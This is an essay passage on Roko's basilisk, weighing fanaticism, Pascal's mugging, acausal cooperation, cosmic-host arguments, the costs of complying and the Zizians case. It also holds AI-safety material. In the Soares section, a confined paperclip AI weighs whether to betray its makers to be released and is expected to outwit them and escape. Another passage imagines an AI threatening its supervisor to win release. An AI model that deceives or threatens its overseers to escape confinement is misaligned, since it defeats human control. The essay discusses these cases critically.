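Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, replaces the requirement to maximize expected utility with a weaker principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every possible payoff, it gives you at least as good a chance of getting that much or more, and for some payoff it gives you a better chance. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first would pay more if the coin landed heads. Tarsney proposes that a choice is rational as long as no available option dominates it.

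On its own, this permits far too much, because dominance doesn't require you to prefer a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51 percent chance of saving 10. Tarsney answers that we rarely choose in isolation. Suppose you care about the total good in the world. You are very unsure what that total is, whatever you do, and this background uncertainty can make one option dominate another even if it wouldn't in isolation.

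He considers an act that has a 50 percent chance of causing one death, a chance *p* of saving two lives, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is positive if *p* is above 25 percent. If you are 95 percent sure of the background total to within a range of 1,000 lives, dominance requires you to perform the act once *p* is above about 25.2 percent, which is almost the same threshold. But when an option is favored only because of a tiny chance of a huge payoff, dominance usually doesn't require you either to choose it or to reject it.

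We can see why by applying the idea to a person who fears the punisher. Suppose her lifetime welfare, leaving the punisher aside, is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of a million units. Losing 1,000 units by complying lowers her chance of reaching any given level in the middle of that range by about 1 in 1,000. Protection from the punisher can raise that chance by at most *d*. So complying doesn't dominate refusing unless *d* is above about 1 in 1,000, however severe the punishment.

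Someone who cares about all the value in the universe, by contrast, might have background uncertainty covering 10²⁰ units. A loss of 1,000 units would then change the probability of reaching any given level of total value by only about 1 in 10¹⁷, so dominance could require her to act on a *d* of two in a trillion. It seems odd that her uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect how she ought to respond to a threat.

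Tarsney's principle also never forbids paying the mugger when paying has the higher expected utility. It permits a frightened person to ignore the basilisk, which may be all she wants, but she can't use it to argue against a friend's decision to comply.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of avoiding the mugging has some such drawback. They imagine that you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. This seems well worth accepting. He then keeps offering swaps, each multiplying the years by ten and the chance by 0.999.

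| Trades made | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 percent |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 percent |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8 percent |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37 percent |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045 percent |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, you are almost certain to die that night. There are only three ways to judge the series:

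- A *reckless* theory approves of the whole series, and so prefers a minute chance of something enormous to any sure good.
- A *timid* theory rejects at least one trade, and so allows a tiny loss of probability to outweigh any increase in the prize.
- A *non-transitive* theory approves of each trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas use "recklessness" to mean nearly what other philosophers call fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good.

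The series also works with suffering. You would probably accept one year of torture for certain rather than a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. You would also prefer that chance of ten years to a 99.8 percent chance of a hundred. If you continue in this way and your preferences are transitive, you must prefer one certain year of torture to a 2 × 10⁻²² chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. The basilisk offers the same kind of bargain, a definite loss now in exchange for a tiny reduction in the chance of something unimaginably bad. To reject it because the chance is tiny, you must say that at some point in the series you would accept ten times as much torture to lower its probability by a thousandth.

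A timid person might reply that if the prize is already enormous, even a slight fall in its probability matters a lot. Beckstead and Thomas answer with the example of a machine that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change it so that it saves 10,000 people, except that 1 percent of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. A second change would improve it again by raising the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowering the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody when it malfunctions. If every change was an improvement, the timid person was wrong to think that a 9.9 percent chance might never be better than the original 10 percent chance, however many people it would save.

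Rejecting transitivity doesn't help much. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, could pay the devil a little for every trade and then pay him again to get the first ticket back.

### Should we accept fanaticism?

Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that we should accept the reckless conclusion. His main example is a choice between two ways to give away $2,000. One charity would certainly save a person from malaria. The other does research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson shares the intuition that choosing the research is absurd, but he doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence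 when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

This is a fair warning, though people err in both directions. Wilkinson also notes that we overestimate the probability of things that come easily to mind, and a vengeful machine comes to mind easily once someone has described it.

Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns facts we cannot affect, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose you reject fanaticism, so in some case you do not judge a long shot better than a safe option. If you are uncertain in the right way about how well those people lived, then adding that uncertain value to both options makes the long shot stochastically dominate the safe one, and you have to judge it better. But you know that if you studied the history, you would go back to denying that the long shot is better, whatever you found. He thinks it is more absurd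 to judge against what you know you would conclude than to accept fanaticism.

Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics break the same rule. If fanaticism is true, some lotteries are better than every prize they could give. If the second of two such lotteries has slightly better prizes than the first, it is the better lottery. But whichever prize you learn it gave, that prize is worse than the first lottery, which you haven't yet played, so you will judge that the second lottery is not better.

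Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity using the idea that distant events shouldn't affect our choices here, but Russell finds a similar conflict in that idea. In lottery W, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. W creates 2 happy lives if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. If distant events don't matter, playing W both here and in another galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. But an extra coin toss can link the prizes in X and Y to the prize in W. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so the pair that must be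 better creates the same total as the worse one.

More limited versions of both principles still support fanaticism, but Russell sees no clear reason to accept the limited versions and reject the general ones. He concludes that "all of these options are strange" and says he doesn't know which is true.

Someone whose only objection to the basilisk is that its probability is tiny is therefore relying on an answer to an unsolved problem. Being unsure which theory of value is right is not enough to avoid the problem. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she maximises expected value across the theories, even a small degree of belief in a reckless one will make her choices reckless.

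But a fanatic wouldn't necessarily comply. She would still need to know that *d* is positive, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that anyone does. She would also have to compare complying with every other use of her $1,000 that has a tiny chance of an enormous outcome, including the research in Wilkinson's example and giving in to any larger threat that another mugger invents. Beckstead and Thomas add that, on reckless theories, any chance of an infinite payoff is better than every guaranteed finite one. A consistent fanatic would therefore probably focus on infinite heavens and hells rather than on an AI whose punishments are very long but finite.

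### Is concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's mugging?

A Pascal's mugging requires a tiny probability as well as high stakes, so concern about catastrophes caused by AI doesn't qualify just because it involves an enormous harm that has never happened. Some critics dismiss all such concern as a Pascal's mugging for that reason. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misapply the term to high stakes of any probability.

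People who worry about AI mostly cite probabilities far too large to count as Pascal's mugging. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, or 10 percent when the question asked specifically about failing to control AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Even much lower estimates are not tiny. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, which is almost four billion times the one-in-a-trillion threshold in our example.

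These figures are judgements and could be badly wrong. They also describe the total risk, which one person can change only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion dollars of safety research would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation would then lower it by about one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. The forum's entry compares this with voting, where a single ballot is very unlikely to decide an election but the result affects millions of people. Anyone who calls the donation a mugging should probably say the same about voting.

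Some arguments about existential risk do resemble Pascal's mugging. Bostrom has estimated that Earth-originating civilisation might one day support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. He argued that even if this figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving billions of people. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the possible benefit, as does the mugger's argument in Bostrom's own dialogue. Tarsney finds it troubling that such reasoning would require us to give up enormous benefits today for a vanishingly small chance of success.

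Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, also rejects arguments of this form. He says people worried about existential risk shouldn't appeal to low probabilities of large impacts, because some ways of reducing the risk have at least a moderate chance of working and are better uses of the money. He adds that someone who says the probability can be as small as you like has stopped caring what the world is like. A person who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe should change her estimate if an AI company's safety tests go well or a new system breaks out of its test environment. A defender of the basilisk who answers every reduction in *d* by imagining a worse punishment never has to change the conclusion.

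## Acausal reasons that do not rest on threats

Someone who rejects every version of the basilisk may still think that acausal reasoning should affect what we do. Several people who work on decision theory and AI have suggested that minds we can never contact give us reasons to be generous to other people's values, or to follow rules we never discussed with those minds.

### Cooperating with strangers across the universe

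*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must reply without communicating. Each can cooperate, which adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. Yet whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting.

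By evidential reasoning, you should cooperate if doing so raises the number of other cooperators you expect by more than 2.5, because each of them is worth $2 to you. With 19 other players, cooperating has to raise your estimate of each one's chance of cooperating by about 13 percentage points. With a million, 0.00025 percentage points would be enough.

On Earth this seldom matters, because we usually have better evidence than our own choices about what other people will do. But several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite, and even an enormous finite universe probably contains many beings who think about such problems much as we do. Oesterheld argues that we are playing a donation game with them, an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

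We can promote these beings' values where we live, even though we can't send them anything. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left in your world. You could reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit to you, or help build a society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares mainly about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If she reasons as you do, your decision to promote her values is evidence that she will promote yours. This works only for agents who care about places they will never see.

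A simplified calculation shows how far the idea could go. Suppose *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce *b* units for her own values, or *B* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If all of them help others, each agent's help has a *k*/*n* chance of reaching you, so you can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *B*, or *kB*. Helping others is therefore better if

*kB* > *b*.

The number of agents doesn't affect what you should do. If each agent can help only one other, you should help a stranger whenever you can do slightly more for her values than for your own. It doesn't matter whether the agents you help can help you, or whether many of them defect, as long as those correlated with you cooperate when you do.

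For now, Oesterheld recommends fairly ordinary things, such as promoting moral reflection, moral pluralism and cooperation between people. He also wants future superintelligent AIs to reason correctly about decision theory, because they would be much better than us at working out what distant agents want. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that did some of the work on the idea, does not currently treat it as a priority, according to CLR's *Overview* of the literature.

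### Who is correlated with us, and what do they want?

One objection is that only near-copies of you are correlated with you, and they already share your values, so you gain little by cooperating with them. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory, though he grants that it is hard to be sure without an agreed formal theory. If cooperation requires a shared decision procedure, as logical decision theorists think, we may have far fewer partners.

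Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do, though Oesterheld expects them to be rare. If you thought that 0.1 percent of the agents who have considered the idea cooperate, and then learned that one agent picked at random does, you would raise your estimate. A group can also contain only so many opposites. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A always does the same as C. Oesterheld measures how closely two agents' choices move together by their covariance, which is at most 1/4. Among *n* agents, the average covariance can't be lower than −1/[4(*n* − 1)], so for 1,001 agents it lies between −1/4,000 and 1/4. This reasoning is reassuring only if we are typical members of the group.

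Agents who want to cooperate must also work out what to do for one another. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three players who think in similar ways can post cake to each other but can't communicate. The numbers in brackets show what each player's cake is worth to her.

| Player | Value of one strawberry cake | Value of one vanilla cake | Starts with | Could end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (5) |
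| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry (4) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (1) | 2 vanilla (2) |

Everyone gains from this division, but so they would from infinitely many others, and a player who sends a slice can't tell what her choice implies about the slices the others will send her. Oesterheld's solution is for everyone to maximise the same weighted sum of all the players' utilities. The players in the example know one another's tastes, but we would have to infer those of distant agents from general facts about evolution and culture. Oesterheld claims only that we can get weak evidence this way.

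### The evidentialist's wager

Most decision theorists who take a side prefer causal decision theory, which gives them no reason to cooperate acausally. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist’s Wager* (2021) that altruists who are unsure which theory is right should usually follow evidential decision theory anyway.

Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time expected you to take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. By causal reasoning, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B. By evidential reasoning, taking only box B saves 8.8 more lives on average than taking both (9.9 versus 1.1).

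If you are 99 percent confident in the causal theory and weight each theory's stakes by your confidence in it, taking both boxes scores 0.99 and taking one box scores 0.088. Suppose other altruists face the same problem, and your taking one box is evidence that raises the probability of each of them doing so by 1 percentage point. Each of them then adds 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes. The causal stakes stay the same, because your choice has no effect on these people.

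| Other correlated altruists | Evidential stakes, in lives | Weighted by 1 percent | Causal stakes, weighted by 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 0.088 | 0.99 |
| 1,025 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | about 88,000 | about 880 | 0.99 |

With more than 1,025 such people, you should take one box. MacAskill and colleagues think the future could easily contain that many. They extend the argument to functional decision theory and to other choices where such theories disagree with causal decision theory.

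The argument assumes that we should hedge between theories, giving some weight to a theory we think is probably wrong if enough is at stake. In support, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book from the year 10,000 that conclusively proves which decision theory is right. You can read it for $5 before you choose, and with lives at stake, it seems reckless not to buy it. But according to each theory, you should save your $5 and make the choice that theory already recommends, so the book is worth buying only if you should take your uncertainty into account. A critic can answer that we are also unsure *how* to do this, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and leave open whether we ought to hedge.

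The wager can also point the other way. If more people tend to do the opposite of what you do than the same, taking one box is evidence that fewer lives will be saved overall, so even a convinced evidential decision theorist should take both. MacAskill and colleagues say that an exact balance between the two groups would be a striking coincidence, and Horosphere could say the same about rival punishers. But MacAskill and colleagues also have some evidence about which group is larger. You know how you reason about the problem, and unless you have grounds to think you are unusual, you can reasonably expect others to be more like you than unlike you. We can't make a similar inference about punishers because we have no example of a superintelligence.

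### Does the wager lead to fanaticism?

Oesterheld denies that his argument is a Pascal's mugging. He compares it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue ones. Similarly, your choice may make little difference to what you should expect from any one distant agent, but a large difference to what you should expect from all of them together.

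This reply works only if the chances are independent. If you doubt that correlations without causes should guide choices at all, your doubt applies to every distant agent at once, as if the balls were either all blue or all white. Someone who is fairly confident in evidential decision theory needn't worry about this, but the wager is meant to persuade people who aren't.

The wager doesn't depend on a tiny probability when the credence is 1 percent, but the same argument applies to much smaller credences. MacAskill and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future human lives. If all those people faced the same choice, with the same weak correlation, the evidential stakes would be almost 10¹⁵ lives, and a credence of about one in a quadrillion would be enough. In an infinite universe, any credence above zero would be enough. Accepting the wager in full is therefore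 very close to accepting fanaticism.

An infinite universe also makes it hard to say what the evidential theory recommends. If infinitely many copies of you each save ten lives or each save one, the total is infinite either way. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the expected value within larger and larger regions centred on you. But the answer can change if we move people around without making anyone better or worse off, which seems wrong. Rules without this flaw tend to leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare.

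The wager also doesn't strengthen the case for obeying the basilisk. Suppose a million other people will probably comply if you do, and you care about all of them. Their choices multiply the expected gain, *dH* − *c*, so if it was already negative, the expected loss grows.

### Norms instead of private bargains

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who has proved theorems relevant to acausal trade, thinks people have focused too much on bargains between two parties, such as a person and a blackmailing AI. In the usual story, one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on. Critch would replace these simulations with the short proofs described earlier.

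His example is a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement "we keep this norm", and write □*x* for "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose the parties follow the rule

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

This means that they keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of their keeping it would be enough to make them keep it. The rule looks circular, but a short proof shows that they do keep the norm:

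1. Any proof of *x* is easy to turn into a proof of "□*x* → *x*", because a true statement follows from anything.
2. By the rule, a proof of "□*x* → *x*" is enough for *x*. So we have now proved that □*x* → *x*.
3. Since we have a proof of □*x* → *x*, the rule gives us *x*.

Critch suggests that civilisations which never meet could settle on shared norms by reasoning of this kind, and that human moral philosophy is already a rough attempt at it. He calls the result acausal normalcy, because he expects many of the norms to be familiar. His main candidates concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border. "Get my consent before entering my home" seems more likely to be a universal norm than "copy this season's fashions". The same norm would require alien civilisations to get our consent before they visit Earth.

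He asks people to be a little kinder and more honest, and to take their time before accepting any supposed cosmic norm. He doesn't think these norms make AI safe, since an AI may never discover them or may ignore them. He also doesn't think they give us any reason to let ourselves die out. An AI that tortured people for failing to help it would presumably violate them.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, agrees that abstract reasoning would usually replace simulation. But she objects that searching for proofs is intractable in general, and that nobody knows how to extend the arguments far beyond simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. She still expects to find a mathematical justification for superrationality another way. She also doubts that cosmic norms would look much like human morality, which reflects the peculiarities of our species and planet. As an example,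 she says that for all we know, most civilisations have some reason to hate logarithmic spirals, and there is a norm against them that we have never heard of.

Even an AI that followed such norms might not extend them to us. Kosoy points out that a very powerful agent has less reason to fear others, that humans may not be advanced enough to qualify, and that our treatment of animals may already have shown that we don't cooperate.

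### Why we shouldn't expect gifts

Some people hope that a misaligned AI would leave humanity a few stars because logical decision theory favours cooperation. Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, thinks this misunderstands the theory. Agents that follow it cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, they would defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it.

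Suppose people have an AI locked up that wants only paperclips, and they offer to release it if it will give them half the universe. Let *x* be the probability that they release it if it would keep the bargain, and *y* the probability that they release it if it would betray them. An honest AI gets half the universe with probability *x*, and a treacherous one gets all of it with probability *y*. The AI therefore has a reason to be honest only if

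*x* > 2*y*.

If its makers can't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one, *x* equals *y* and the AI does better by betraying them. If they release it because a 50 percent chance of honesty seems a good gamble, treacherous AIs benefit too. Soares adds that people who understood an AI's mind well enough to check its promise could probably build one that helped them without a bargain. He also thinks a real paperclip maximiser would outwit its makers and escape.

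Ignorance of how a future AI would act protects people from the basilisk, but it also stops them from making good bargains, because someone deciding whether to release an AI can't make that decision depend on whether it would really keep its side of the bargain. Soares allows that kind aliens might one day buy stored scans of human brains from the AI and give those people somewhere to live, but then we would survive because of the aliens' compassion, not the AI's decision theory.

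Oesterheld's proposal requires that agents who could benefit our values be correlated with us, but not that the AI repay us in this way. Soares's argument gives us reason not to assume that an AI is correlated with us just because it uses a logical decision theory.

### Respecting a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) addresses the builders of superintelligence. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful minds whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations elsewhere in the universe, whoever is running a simulation we live in, or a god. If its members agree on norms, we may have moral and prudential reasons to follow them. For example, if you share a train compartment with people who all want the window open, Bostrom says you may have moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough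 to shut it. The prudential reason is that the host might treat us, or things we care about, according to how we behave.

He recommends that we approach the host with humility and build any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms and doesn't insist on getting its own way. He also warns that "game theory may be morally suspect", since the host might judge how we reach our decisions.

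Bostrom also argues that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence could work out the host's wishes and act on them far better than we can. He tentatively concludes that, other things being equal, the host would dislike delays that make us much more likely never to build one. The host might not mind if a leading developer paused for six months to check its safety measures, since competitors would eventually catch up. A six-month moratorium imposed by governments around the world would be worse, because opposition to AI might harden and make the ban permanent. As long as the risk of never building superintelligence stays low, the host may prefer that we solve the alignment problem first.

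In Roko's argument too, a powerful mind we have never observed wants superintelligence to exist, and what happens to us may depend on whether we cooperate. Bostrom makes no threats and qualifies almost every step, but his argument still depends on some account of what these minds want.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) doubts that we have an acausal reason of this kind. It identifies five assumptions, each relying on the earlier ones: that advanced minds are rational in some sense we would recognise, that some of them can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos, that some of those preferences bind us morally or prudentially, and that a superintelligence could discover them. If each had a 50 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 3 percent.

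Some civilisations might prefer to hide, to leave others alone, or to lie dormant for billions of years until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient. Those that developed very differently might be only weakly correlated with one another. *What can we say about the cosmic host* also distinguishes norms, which several parties uphold because they expect the others to do so, from rules that one party can impose on everyone else with negligible effort. If the host's rules were imposed in this way, we would have less moral reason to obey them, and our reasons would be mainly prudential. That would bring Bostrom's proposal closer to Roko's. According to the post, humility is sensible but gives us little practical guidance unless we know what the norms are.

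### Is the modesty principled or convenient?

Someone who followed Oesterheld's practical advice, or Critch's, would mostly be more considerate than before. Roko's AI wanted all of its victims' disposable income.

This difference arises partly because Oesterheld and Critch ask what a vast and varied population of minds would want, while Roko's argument relies on a single mind with one particular demand. If we know almost nothing about the members of such a population, we can rely only on wishes that most of them probably share, such as the wish that others cooperate. Oesterheld's inequality also limits what he can ask of you, because *B* depends on how much good you can do for other agents' values, whereas a defender of the basilisk can make *H* as large as the argument needs.

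But the advice is modest mainly because we know so little. If we learned that most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals, Critch's reasoning would give us some reason to stop making them. Oesterheld's inequality is already demanding if we take it literally, since a person who has devoted her life to reducing suffering would have to stop whenever she could do slightly more for a stranger's values. If enough correlated agents faced the same choice, the evidentialist's wager could favour a drastic act as easily as a kind one.

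We might accept these arguments too easily because we like their conclusions. We already have ordinary reasons to be kind and honest, so we lose little by following this advice if the acausal reasoning behind it is wrong. Because of those ordinary reasons, good advice is also only weak evidence that the acausal reasoning is right. The acausal reasoning matters more when it would change a decision, such as which decision theory to build into an AI, or whether to oppose a moratorium because it might become permanent. In those cases, we would be relying on guesses about what distant minds want and how closely their choices are tied to ours.

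## What acting on the threat, or dwelling on it, costs

The argument for complying works only if *c*, the cost of doing what the punisher wants, is small compared with the harm avoided. Most examples so far set *c* at $1,000. Roko's AI demanded far more, and the $1,000 figure leaves out the effects of complying on other people.

### The price of complying

Roko's AI punished donors who gave less than all of their disposable income. Another AI might ask for less, but nobody knows how much would be enough. Suppose that the punisher will exist with probability *p*, and that it will spare anyone whose lifetime donations reach a certain amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million. Each $1,000 you give then lowers your chance of punishment by *p*/1,000. If each dollar is worth one unit to you, however few you have left, and the punishment is as bad as losing 10¹⁵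 units, giving the first $1,000 is worthwhile when *p* is above one in a billion. The same is true of every further $1,000, so anyone who gives a little for this reason should keep going until she has given the whole million or run out of money.

In some versions of the argument, people must help speed up AI to avoid punishment, which could take up a whole career and might endanger everyone. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) quotes an engineer at Anthropic who thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that 10,000 people working to speed up AI together raise that chance from 10 to 11 percent. Each person's share of the increase is one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. The table counts each death as a loss of 10 million units and keeps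 the punishment at 10¹⁵.

| What complying involves | Cost in units | *d* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| One donation of $1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| $20,000 a year for 40 years | 800,000 | 800 in a trillion |
| A career that raises the risk of extinction by one in a million | 80 billion | about 1 in 12,500 |

Someone who cares only about herself can ignore nearly all of the last row, because her own extra chance of dying is a loss of just 10 units. For an impartial person, *d* must be 80 million times as large in that row as in the first. A defender can still reply by imagining a worse punishment, but as with Pascal's mugger, it may also be less likely.

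Fear of punishment could also make people less careful. If the AI punishes delay, every month a company spends on safety tests counts against its staff, so a frightened engineer has a motive to skip the tests.

Giving money to reduce existential risk, as Roko's AI would require, doesn't have this drawback and may do a lot of good. But a donor who gives out of fear has less reason to ask whether her money achieves anything, because Roko's AI would judge her by the share of her income she gave. She could satisfy it by supporting a useless project, as long as she believed in it.

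### People who claim to speak for a future AI

A future AI can't tell anyone today what it wants or collect money from them. A person who decides to comply therefore has to rely on other people's accounts of its wishes, and some of those people may be lying or deluded.

Suppose a stranger tells a woman that the AI will punish her unless she gives him $1,000. If the punishment is severe enough, the usual expected-value calculation favors paying, even if she thinks it lowers her chance of punishment by only two in a trillion. The next stranger needs no better evidence than the first. If one comes every week, she will pay $52,000 in a year, and more will come once they hear that she pays. A stranger might also tell her to stop seeing friends who doubt him, or to keep his instructions secret.

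The case for a policy of refusing is much stronger against the stranger than against the punisher itself. The stranger exists now, can find out whether she pays, and can come back if she does. She can hope to reduce future demands by refusing this one, like a government that refuses to pay kidnappers, and this reasoning doesn't require an unusual decision theory. She also loses little by refusing, because the stranger's word is almost no evidence of what a future AI will do.

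An existing AI system could also use the argument, by telling its supervisor that some later version will punish whoever kept it confined. This would no longer be an acausal threat, since the AI would be making it directly. It would also show the supervisor that the system is willing to threaten people, which is a good reason not to release it.

### How many people does the idea frighten?

People can suffer from the idea without complying with the threat. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong users, some said they had felt anxious about the basilisk, but the survey didn't measure how bad the anxiety was or how long it lasted.

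*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post by a LessWrong moderator, describes more serious cases. The moderator writes that about once a month a new user arrives worried about the basilisk or some other kind of acausal extortion. The user posts about it, others explain why there is nothing to fear, and the user then asks about a special case the explanation didn't cover. The moderator found that no amount of explanation really satisfied these people, because they could always wonder whether they had misunderstood it.

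This is an informal impression, not a study. A dozen people a year is enough to show that the idea distresses some readers. We can't work out what proportion, because nobody knows how many people come across the idea or how many suffer without posting. We also can't tell whether the basilisk made these people anxious or whether they were already anxious and fixed on it. The moderator thinks both happen, and that it is hard for the person concerned to tell which.

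Clinicians who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder see a similar pattern. Someone has a frightening thought, seeks reassurance, feels better for a while, then finds a new doubt and seeks reassurance again. Each round helps keep the fear going. The similarity doesn't mean that everyone who worries about the basilisk has the disorder, but it would explain why a good refutation sometimes doesn't end the worry.

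The moderator accordingly advises people to stop trying to settle the question and find something else interesting to think about. The post also recommends the following:

- Get enough sleep, food and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is difficult.
- Spend time with friends, and ask one of them to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, in person or by video. The limit makes it easier for the friend to agree.
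- Talk to a therapist, or try a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy if finding a therapist is too hard.
- See a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. The moderator guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical treatment plays a part in more than 30 percent of cases that last longer than a month.

The moderator calls all of these first guesses and has never seen anyone go from really worried to not worried. But the advice to see a professional doesn't depend on the moderator having seen someone recover. Somebody who can't sleep or work because of an idea has reason enough to see a doctor, whether or not she can say what is wrong with the idea.

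The post also argues briefly against thinking about the subject. If acausal extortion is dangerous, thinking about it makes things worse, and if it isn't, worrying is a waste of time. This argument leaves out a possibility the post lists earlier, that the danger is real and something practical can be done about it. The argument may not calm an anxious reader, since it implies that her own thoughts might put her in danger. Forbidding a thought also tends to bring it back. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students not to think about a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did, and the students rang it repeatedly.

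A better reason to stop is that more thinking is unlikely to change what she does. Information helps her decide only if it might change her choice. She would need to know what a future superintelligence will punish, and she can't discover that by going over the same argument again at night. If she spends an hour a day on it, she loses 365 hours in a year, or about nine working weeks.

The moderator knows about 100 people who take acausal trade seriously but are relaxed about it. They are presumably not typical, since people upset by the subject would have been less likely to stay. But they show that someone can find this kind of reasoning plausible and still live a normal life.

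### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

Press reports have also connected the basilisk with the Zizians, a group named after the blogger Ziz LaSota. WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes them as very bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender identity, veganism and the treatment of animals. The authorities call LaSota the group's leader. Her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

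There is good evidence that LaSota took some version of the idea seriously. The New York Times reported in 2025 that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to expect an alliance of all unfriendly AIs to torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

This is almost the reverse of Roko's threat. His AI would punish people for doing too little to save the world, while LaSota feared punishment for trying, so complying would have meant stopping. Press accounts also say that the group read timeless decision theory as a demand to resist blackmail and other wrongs whatever the consequences, which is an extreme form of refusal. So even if we knew that these ideas had shaped what the group did, its members wouldn't be an example of people obeying the basilisk.

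The authorities link six deaths to the group. One member died in 2022 during an attack on a landlord in California, and the landlord was killed in January 2025. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania on the last day of 2022. A border agent, David Maland, and another member died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025.

The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial. In June, prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents, which she denies. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Her case had its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September 2026, and the government was still handing over evidence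 to her lawyers (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

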